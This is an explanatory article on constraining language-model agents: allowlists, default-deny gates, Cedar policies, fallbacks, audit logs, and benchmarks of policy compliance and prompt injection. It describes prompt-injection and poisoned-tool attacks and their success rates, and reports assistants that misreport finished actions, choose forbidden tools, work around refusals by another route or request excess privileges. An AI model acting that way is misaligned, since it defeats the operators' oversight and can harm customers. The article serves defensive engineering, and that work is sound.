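# Engineering constraints on language-model products: permitted actions, deterministic fallbacks and audit logs

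## A language model as one part of a larger program

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot look up an order or move money on its own, so companies that want it to do such things build ordinary software around it. That software determines what the model receives, which of its outputs become actions and what gets recorded. Engineers also put constraints in this software, because the model can answer the same request differently at different times and some of those answers are wrong. The main constraints are limits on permitted actions, fallbacks (predetermined behaviour that takes over when the model's output is missing, invalid, doubtful or refused) and audit logs (lasting records of what someone requested and what the product did in response).

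### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that can use three functions. `lookup_order` reads an order, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `escalate_case` hands the conversation to a member of staff. The shop's written policy allows refunds for faulty items within 30 days of delivery, limits them to what the customer paid, and requires a person to approve any refund above $100. A customer writes that the kettle in order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The kettle cost $40 and was delivered nine days ago.

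The message goes first to the host program, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs its tools and returns its answers. The host program assembles a prompt, a single long text containing the shop's instructions, the policy, a description of the three functions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model's output might then be this line:

`{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

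The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request for the host program to run a named function with given arguments. Nothing has happened to the order yet. The host program reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output is a request to refund $40 on order A173. The host program passes it to the payment system, which returns a confirmation, and a third call to the model produces the sentence that the customer reads.

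*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial built around a similar support assistant, describes this as a loop. The model produces an output from the system's current state, the host program parses that output into an action, and the action returns an observation that becomes part of the next state. The refund is a state-changing action, meaning it alters something outside the conversation. Every such action has to go through the host program, so a company can stop it there whatever text the model has produced.

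### Why the same request gets different answers

A model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting the company can choose. Hydari and Iqbal work through an invented example with four candidates for the next token, treating each function name as one token for simplicity. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At $T = 1$, these become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder, the code that picks the token, usually draws at random with these probabilities, so about one run in five would start by escalating the case, while most would start by looking up the order.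 The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one different draw can lead to a different action, a different result from the shop's database and a different outcome for the customer.

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely. At $T = 0.5$ the lookup has a probability of 0.869, and at zero the decoder takes the highest-scoring token. Even at zero, answers to the same prompt can vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

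The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up the sums. The scores for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can reverse their order, and the texts diverge from there. Rounding also affects random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

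Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the sums whatever the batch size. With that change all 1,000 of He's answers came out the same. It costs speed: in a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds in place of 26, with code that He had not fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives similar results for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. One test that produced 18 different outputs over 50 trials in normal mode produced a single output in the deterministic mode. (Deterministic means giving the same output every time for the same input and state.)

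Deterministic output helps the shop less than it might seem to, because two customers with broken kettles will not word their complaints identically, the order database changes by the minute, and the model's supplier may replace the model. Repeatable output helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but it is not evidence that the output is correct, since a deterministic model that has a refund rule wrong will get it wrong every time.

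### Instructions and checks

The shop could instruct the model in the prompt never to refund more than the customer paid. This makes an excessive refund less likely, perhaps much less likely with a good model, but doesn't rule it out. If the model outputs a $400 refund for the $40 kettle and the payment function accepts any amount, the customer gets $400. The shop could instead add a line to the host program that rejects any refund larger than what the customer paid. The $400 refund would then always fail, regardless of the prompt or how the model arrived at the figure.

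Most products enforce some rules in code and state others only in text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants in a simulated airline and shop, where the code returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The airline's baggage allowances, which vary with membership and cabin class, appear only in the policy text, and the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters. In the typical failure described in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the assistant finishes the task but silently breaks the policy, and the tool runs the offending call without returning an error. This happened with most state-changing calls by an unconstrained assistant in the paper's airline tests.

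Code can enforce only what it can compute. For example, it can compare $400 with $40 but can't determine whether the kettle was really broken.

### Three ways the shop can come to harm

The assistant might make a wrong statement, such as telling a customer that sale items have a 90-day right of return when they have none. The customer may rely on that promise, and a check on function calls can't catch it because the model called no function. The assistant might also take a wrong action, such as issuing the $400 refund or refunding $40 on somebody else's order. A check can stop this kind of error before the money leaves. The last harm appears three weeks later, when an accountant finds a refund that nobody can explain and the shop has kept only the assistant's closing message. The refund may have been correct, but the shop can't show that it was, or find the fault if it wasn't.

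These harms need different remedies and do not always occur together. An assistant can make a false statement about an action, such as reporting a refund that never happened. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that for this reason grades assistants on the records they leave in the database rather than on what they claim to have done. For reconstructing events, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole path, including the assembled prompt, the raw output, the parsed tool call, its result and any retries, because the final answer often does not show where a run went wrong.

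### Repeated attempts

A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs to know how often the assistant succeeds, and also whether it succeeds every time on the same kind of request. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that all of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and compute

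$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. If three of four runs succeed and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 0.5.

If an assistant succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance that it succeeds on all of eight independent attempts is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a single task. If each of twenty steps goes right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. This assumes that nothing catches a mistake before the end. A check that rejects a bad tool call and lets the model try again improves the odds, which is one reason to put checks between steps as well as at the end.

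Measured success rates fall more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of their shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 2% on all eight. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for assistants, shows the same pattern, with an average of 0.722 for one attempt and 0.596 for five, where equal difficulty would give about 0.20. The rates fall slowly because some tasks are harder than others. An assistant that always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half scores 50% at every value of $k$. This is fairly good news for the shop, since failures that cluster in particular kinds of request are easier to find in testing and to route to a person, provided somebody thought to test those kinds of request.

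### Two tests that researchers use

Much of the evidence on constraints comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants. A second language model simulates the customer, and the assistant under test must follow a written policy while using functions that read or change a database for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. Code then scores each task, chiefly by checking the final state of the database or of the customer's simulated phone. An assistant can therefore pass without following the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that in the original version, an assistant that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation can still leave the database in the right state.

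Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telephone tasks in the 2025 paper. In a February 2026 run by Sierra, listed on LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, the open model Qwen3.5 averaged 97.8% on the telephone tasks, 84.4% on the shop tasks and 81.5% on the airline tasks. A model that scores high on one set of tasks can score much lower on another. The same page lists Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, in October 2026, at 94.7% on the telephone tasks and 69.9% on the shop tasks, figures that Aleph Alpha reported itself.

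Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a harder set of banking tasks, in which the assistant has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them, and 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules after finding them. Qwen3.8 Max has since taken first place in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranking with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. These models still fail about half the time on tasks that resemble the work of a bank's help desk.

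AgentDojo tests for prompt injection, in which text in the model's input, such as an email or web page, gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions. According to Yu and colleagues, the test combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, then checks the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. These attacks are possible because the shop's instructions and the text of a stranger's email reach the model in the same prompt. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare this with an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as a program.

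### Principles from the 1970s

Computer security dealt with untrustworthy programs long before language models existed, and people who constrain these products mostly reuse its principles. Zhang and colleagues trace them to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", which set out eight. Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so the shop's assistant can read the current customer's orders but can't read other customers' orders or change prices. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including the fifth refund in a conversation, even if the first four were fine. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses an action unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people notice and report, whereas a mistake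 in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.

Three years earlier, James Anderson had described the component that would do the checking, the reference monitor, in a planning study for the US Air Force. It stands between programs and the resources they use. Programs must be unable to tamper with it or go around it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model cannot meet that standard, since any text in its prompt may alter its behaviour and nobody can test it completely. A few dozen lines of code in the host program that compare a refund with an order might meet it. Engineers call such code a gate. Before each tool call runs, the gate permits it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The gate does not check the false promise of a 90-day return, because the model can make that promise in its reply without calling a function.

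## Lists of permitted actions

A gate checks each tool call against an allowlist, which lists the actions the product may carry out and the permitted values for their arguments. The simplest allowlist is a fixed menu. A shop could number five actions, such as showing the returns policy or texting the customer a delivery link, and have the host program run the action whose number the model outputs. Engineers call this the action-selector pattern. The model supplies no arguments, so the worst it can do is choose the wrong action. But it can't issue a refund this way, because a refund needs an order and an amount.

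### What an entry can restrict

If an action takes arguments, its entry in the list also has to cover them. At a minimum, the entry gives each argument a type. If `issue_refund` takes text for the order and a number for the amount, the gate can reject a refund of "about forty dollars", but a type check alone still allows a refund of 40,000.

A rule can limit a permitted action to a range of values. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, shows a refund rule written in Cedar, a language for permissions. The stated limit is $500 or less, but the code reads `amount < 500` and would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error does little harm, but the opposite error would allow a refund that should be refused, so it is worth testing rules at their limits.

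Rules can also depend on who is logged in, as long as the gate gets this information from the login system and not from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's tool call and may be wrong, so the gate can only check it against a limit.

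An entry can restrict where a value came from. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the same session within the past hour, so a transfer to an account number the model made up fails. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) ties values to more specific sources. When a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, the recipient has to come from that file. If an attacker's message proposes another account, the payment fails the check even though the tool and the amount are the same. This check doesn't help when the attacker has fooled the user. In one test task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and ToolFence allows the payment.

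Limits on rate and running total require a record of earlier calls. AWS gives one rule that refuses a fourth transfer within five minutes and another that refuses any transfer bringing the five-minute total to 3,000. It warns that both rules count within a single session, and that a caller who supplies the session identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. A business that wants a hard limit should count in its own records. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that simultaneous requests can also defeat a limit. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 cap, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

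### The refund rule

The shop's entry for `issue_refund` might look like this:

```
permit issue_refund(order_id, amount) when
  order(order_id).customer == session.customer
  and 0 < amount <= order(order_id).paid
  and order(order_id).refund_count == 0
  and refunded_today + amount <= 2000
```

Here `order` fetches the shop's own record, `session.customer` is the account the customer logged in to, and `refunded_today` is the total the assistant has paid out to all customers that day. The 30-day limit and the $100 threshold for human approval would each add a line.

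Suppose the owner of order A173, the $40 kettle, is logged in and the assistant has refunded $600 so far today. A call to refund $40 on A173 meets all four conditions, so the gate lets it run. A minute later the model sends the same call again, perhaps because the payment system was slow to confirm the first refund. The order now has one refund, so the third condition fails. Then the customer gives the number of a neighbour's order, B208, and the model sends a call to refund $25 on it. The record shows a different owner, so the first condition fails regardless of what the customer told the model.

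If the two identical calls had arrived together, both might have passed the check for an earlier refund and run. ToolFence avoids this by checking the limit and reserving the use in a single step. If it can't confirm whether a payment went through, it keeps the reservation until somebody reconciles the records.

The entry also needs facts that the call doesn't contain. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, its rules can use the caller's identity, the action and its input values, the time and earlier events in the session. That list doesn't include the shop's order database, so the shop would have to make the refund function compare the refund with the amount paid, or rely on what an earlier lookup in the session returned.

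### Schema-constrained output

A gate can check only a tool call that the host program can parse. Many suppliers of models therefore offer schema-constrained output. The company describes the permitted fields and their types in a schema, and software turns the schema into a grammar, a formal description of every valid output. At each step the software works out which tokens could come next under the grammar and sets the probability of all the others to zero, which engineers call masking. After `"amount":`, for example, only tokens that can begin a number remain. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token gets the new probability

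$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)}$$

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a grammar that allows only looking up the order and escalating would raise the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.759 and the probability of escalating from 0.202 to 0.241.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) guarantees that any finished output fits the grammar, but warns that the model may not finish and the content may be wrong. A schema can encode part of the allowlist, such as the names of the three functions or a maximum amount, but it can't establish who owns order A173.

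Engineers have long suspected that strict formats make models reason worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, and found that most of the loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt. On six open models, that request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for masking. Letting the model work out its answer in free text first recovered most of the loss. The request had almost no effect on the accuracy of three recent commercial models, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse when masking enforced formats other than JSON, which the shop uses for its tool calls.

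Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026) kept the prompt and format the same and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limiting the permitted values, for instance to exactly four letters in a puzzle whose answers always have four. Few real fields are that predictable. The two papers probably disagree about masking partly because they score answers differently. Lee and colleagues recovered answers from malformed output where they could, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it. The second method is closer to the shop's situation, since the host program can't run a malformed call.

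Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given line of reasoning, masking can't lower the chance of the right answer as long as the grammar permits that answer, but it can still do harm. Suppose a shop's customer disputes a late fee, and the schema's `reason` field allows only "late delivery" and "billing error". Without a mask, the model begins with "late" 60% of the time, almost always continuing with "fee", and otherwise writes "billing error". The host program could reject "late fee" and retry, which would give "billing error" nearly every time. With the mask, the model has to continue "late" with "delivery", so 60% of the outputs are valid and wrong. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that masking token by token does not usually give the same probabilities as keeping only the model's valid outputs. In small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that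 enforcing a schema shifted errors from malformed output to valid wrong answers, which retrying after a parsing failure does not fix. The shop could add "other" to the permitted reasons and send those cases to a person.

Output that fits a schema can often be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 restaurant orders. With masking, every output fitted the schema, but the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders right, and the worst, Gemma-2-2B, got 2%. When asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3-30B put avocado in both. Gemma accepted an order of satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Stronger models also make mistakes. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, extract facts from documents into a schema, and the best got 83% of the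 values right on ordinary text. Their scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American", but a payment system also needs the exact account number.

### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

If a user is never allowed to issue refunds, the host program can leave `issue_refund` out of the tools it describes to the model, or describe it and refuse any call to it. AWS's product omits tools that its rules would always refuse, but still checks every call in case the model names a tool that was not on its list. The program shouldn't hide a tool that the user is sometimes allowed to use. The kettle's owner is entitled to one refund, so the shop has to show `issue_refund` and check each call.

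*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared hiding tools from a model with telling the model not to use them. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and Slack, which followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In each of 200 tasks, an assistant with one role, such as analytics, received a request that called for a tool from another role, such as payments. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and the rest led up to the operation with a harmless first step.

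Three models did all the tasks under three conditions. In the first, they could see every tool from both roles. In the second, they saw the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the model and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

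| Model | All tools visible | Prompt forbids some | Proxy removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped a lot with Llama and much less with Qwen. The test may make prompts look somewhat worse than they are in use, because Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt and forced the models to call a tool in every task, so they could not decline. All three models are also small by current standards.

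The zeros follow from the design, because the model chooses from a list that lacks the forbidden tools, and if it names one anyway, the proxy rejects the call. A model that requested a forbidden tool every time would get the same score. This assumes that the roles and labels are correct, that nobody can forge a login token and that nobody has tampered with the register of tools. The zeros also cover only the choice of tool, so an assistant whose role includes refunds could still refund the wrong order.

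*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a similar test with a forged record in the prompt. GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call every time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The outside check refuses any such call without a signed token, so none could run. Haiku's rate was 11.5% in Uppala's test, so a model's behavior in one situation may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well attempt fewer forbidden calls. A company would have to measure that for each new model, whereas the proxy works the same way with all of them.

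Hiding a tool can lead the model to use an unsuitable one instead. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy, this time leaving them free to call nothing. With the proxy in place, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 86% and Llama in only 29%. In the other 71%, Llama called a tool that could not do the job. It did even worse when it could see the forbidden tools and only the prompt restricted it. *T-Lens* (2026) tries to catch such calls by reading signals inside the model about whether the available tools fit the request. It stopped 55% of inappropriate calls on one benchmark and 17% on another. If the host program leaves a tool visible and refuses the call, it can return the reason, which the model can then explain to the customer.

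### How lists fail

A single entry can permit far too much. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a function `run_sql(query)`, which runs any command on the order database. Even if this is the only entry on the list, the assistant can read, change or delete anything the database account allows. The argument is text, so a type check accepts every command. A narrow function like `lookup_order` does the same job for the customer and is much easier to constrain.

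Payment functions have this problem in a milder form. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised tool calls and found that a check on the tool's name alone let 89% of them through. Adding a check on where the values came from reduced this to 81%, a check on the stage of the task to 41%, and a limit on the number of uses to under 2%. None of these checks blocked a legitimate call. The size of each reduction means little, because the researchers themselves added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the collection. In a separate, more informative experiment, removing only the checks on argument values from ToolFence raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

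Permitted calls can also do harm in combination. An assistant may need to read customers' addresses and send email, but emailing a customer's address to a stranger is a leak. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies attacks in which data that the assistant is allowed to read ends up in the arguments of a tool that it is allowed to call. It proposes checking the purpose, the destination and the individual fields before the call runs. Cedar's rules apply to one call at a time, so they can't express "no outside email after reading confidential data". Dogwood, an extension that AWS released in 2026, can express this because its rules may refer to earlier calls. InfoQ reports that Dogwood needs a trustworthy log of those calls, that its checks can take longer as the log grows, and that it doesn't support the mathematical analysis that Cedar allows.

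Some tools come from outside suppliers, who can change them after the company has approved them. A supplier, or an attacker who has gained control of its server, can add instructions to the description that the model reads. ToolFence guards against this by taking its rules from a reviewed copy of each tool's details. In its tests on poisoned descriptions, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time against an unprotected assistant running on Qwen3-max and 6.1% of the time with ToolFence. A reviewed copy doesn't help if the supplier leaves the description alone and changes the code, and a list that identifies tools by name would still permit the changed tool. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, built eight harmful tools of this kind and mixed them with eight harmless ones. Their best method, which ran each tool and observed its effects, classified 88% of the 16 correctly.

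Lists also tend to grow. Whenever the gate blocks a legitimate action (a false refusal), somebody has a reason to widen a rule, but few people have a reason to narrow it later. Such changes may be hard to spot. In one of AWS's examples, a bulk discount applies to orders of 50 items or more unless they include limited editions. An editor changes the exception to cover only limited editions in quantities above 200. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it gives a discount to an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused. AWS's analysis tool translates both versions into formulas, compares them and reports that the new one permits more. It can also detect a rule that permits everything, such as one that accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

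Keeping the list fixed can also reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. ToolFence allows a second model to approve permissions that the original list lacked. When Li and colleagues switched this off, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an assistant with no protection, and attacks succeeded almost as often as before. But attackers could exploit the approvals by spreading instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step. The second model sometimes approved such actions. On a benchmark of these attacks, 29.4% still succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max.

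## Refusing every action that no rule permits

An allowlist limits an assistant only if the gate refuses everything that is not on it, a policy engineers call default deny. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle to tool calls, and it matters most when the system changes. If a developer gives the shop's assistant a new function, `change_address`, and nobody writes a rule for it, every call to it fails. If the gate refused only the actions on a list of forbidden ones, the function would work for everyone from the first day, and a thief could use it to redirect another customer's parcel.

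One broad rule can undo default deny. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, sets up a gate for an insurer that refuses every action by default. The tutorial then adds a rule that lets every logged-in user call every tool, and a second rule that forbids policyholders one of them. The gate now works as a list of prohibitions, so the next tool the insurer adds will be open to all policyholders until someone forbids it.

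### How the gate decides

Suppose a customer reports that a $180 coffee machine, order C512, arrived broken, and the model outputs a call to refund $180. The host program passes the call to the gate before running anything. The gate first checks that the call parses and names a known function, and refuses it otherwise.

Next, the gate establishes who is asking. The login system identifies the customer, and the assistant should have its own identity, because the shop may let staff make refunds that the assistant isn't allowed to make. The gate then gathers the facts required to apply the rules, taking order C512's owner, price paid, delivery date and any earlier refunds from the shop's database and not from the conversation.

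The gate then evaluates the rules in a fixed order and permits the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The refund for the coffee machine meets every condition except the $100 threshold, so the call goes to a member of staff. If she approves it, the gate checks the facts again, since another refund may have gone through while she was reading. It then runs exactly the call she saw.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, treat the decision as a function of four things:

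$$\text{decision} = D(t, a, s, P)$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ its arguments, $s$ the current state of the session and $P$ the policy in force. The decision is to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Agentao, an open-source program for running assistants, works through these steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. Refuse if a built-in safety check marks the call as dangerous.
2. Refuse if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
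3. Refuse if the call matches a prohibition set for this particular run.
4. Apply the first matching rule written by the company or user.
5. Apply the first matching rule of the general mode, such as "full access".
6. Ask a person if the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise run the call.

The last step departs from default deny. Agentao refuses unknown tools, but it runs a known tool that no rule mentions unless somebody has marked the tool as needing confirmation. The shop would have to change Agentao to refuse the tool instead of running it. The paper's customer-support example has a different weakness, because its gate relies on the model's rating of its own work. The assistant can send a reply if the `confidence` field in the tool call, which the model fills in, is at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues did not measure how well the gate performs.

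### When two rules conflict

In steps 4 and 5, Agentao applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission near the top of the list can keep a later prohibition from applying. Agentao therefore checks prohibitions for a particular run earlier, in step 3. Cedar, the language of AWS's gate, avoids this problem by ignoring the order of the rules. It allows an action only if at least one permitting rule matches and no forbidding rule does, so it refuses any action that no rule matches. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that Cedar's decisions always follow this scheme.

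A rule that forbids an action must override any rule that permits it, because different people write the rules at different times. For example, a shop might forbid refunds on orders under investigation for fraud, and a year later somebody in marketing might permit instant refunds for platinum customers. If permissions took precedence, the new rule would cancel the old one for those customers, and the fraud team would have to read every later rule to know whether its own still applied.

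Refusing every action that no rule permits causes some false refusals. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers can't get the refunds that the first rule permits.

### A narrower policy for each task

A policy that covers every task is usually too broad for any one of them. In *Trident* (2026), for example, a user asks an assistant to handle a caterer's email that her manager forwarded and to pay the invoice. The email determines what needs doing, so nobody can write the exact permissions before the assistant reads it. The email may also contain an attacker's instructions.

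Trident therefore uses three policies. An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, which might allow payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file. When a task arrives, a language model that sees only the user's request, the root policy and the tool descriptions writes a task ceiling. For the caterer task, the ceiling allows one payment, as well as replies to Jane and one vendor contact. The same model writes the task policy, which sets what the assistant may currently do. At first, the task policy allows the assistant to read Jane's email and reply to her. The payment rule takes effect only after a lookup in the company's vendor records supplies the account number.

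Before the task starts, code checks that

$$A(P_0) \subseteq A(P_{\text{ceil}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}})$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows and $P_0$ is the first version of the task policy. The model that writes the narrower policies may write bad ones, but it can't go beyond what the administrator allowed.

Trident allows a call that passes all three policies. A second payment to the caterer, for a damage fee, passes the root policy but exceeds the ceiling, so Trident asks the user. A payment to a "new" account named in the email fails the root policy, and Trident refuses it without asking, so an attacker can't get it approved by persuading the user. The model that plans the work never reads the email. A separate model reads it and returns answers of fixed types, such as a yes/no answer or one of the three vendors.

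The researchers tested this on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend on the same content that carries the attack. The table's attack success rates for Trident assume that the user approves every request.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Trident | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% |
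| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |

No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of those requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed.

When nobody was attacking, GPT-4.1 completed about 86% of the tasks without a defence and 61% with Trident. Each attacked run with Trident cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an unprotected assistant. Despite their prominence in the design, the root policies provided less of the protection on this benchmark than the other parts did. When the researchers replaced them with generic policies that allowed all reading and sent every unlisted change to the user, attack success with GPT-4.1 rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

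### When the gate itself fails

The gate is a program, so it can crash or respond too late. The host program can then refuse the call (failing closed) or run it (failing open). Payments should fail closed, because the shop can pay a delayed refund the next day but may never recover a wrong one. The host program should also run a call only after the gate explicitly approves it.

If a Cedar rule produces an error, for instance by reading a field that doesn't exist, Cedar skips that rule and still applies the others. A broken permission then leads to refusals, but a broken prohibition no longer blocks anything. Cedar's designers accepted this because otherwise one faulty rule added to 100 good ones could make an application refuse every request. Cedar lists the faulty rules along with its decision, so the shop could refuse all refunds whenever that list isn't empty.

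Deciding whether to allow actions while the permission gate is down is harder when a delay causes harm. Suppose a bank's assistant can block stolen cards. If it refuses to act during an outage, the thief can keep spending, whereas the bank can quickly undo a mistaken block. Allowing the action without the gate's approval, known as failing open, may be right for that function, provided the card system itself checks that the card belongs to the logged-in customer. For some actions, such as changing a patient's dose, neither allowing nor refusing is acceptable, and a person has to take over. A company should decide what to do for each action before an outage and keep the list of actions that fail open short, since an attacker who can crash the gate can use all of them.

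### Routes around the gate

A gate controls only the calls that pass through it. If the assistant can run its own code and find the payment system's password, it can pay a refund without using the gate.

When an action is refused or fails, models sometimes try another route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the assistant continue by another approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. After each refusal, Agentao sends the model a message telling it not to attempt the action by other means. The message may help, but it is only another instruction in the prompt.

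The systems below the gate therefore need limits of their own. One way to set them is to give the assistant narrow credentials. If its payment key can only refund existing orders, up to $100 each, the payment system will reject a $400 refund even if the gate lets it through. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The attempt would have been harmless if Claude's account couldn't grant such a role.

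A product can also block network connections to all systems except those it needs. Even reading a web page can leak data, because the requested address can contain a customer's details. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a gate and found that exempting page requests from the gate's checks raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%. Trident's one failure on AgentDojo with a careful user was also a page request, which its root policy allowed without approval.

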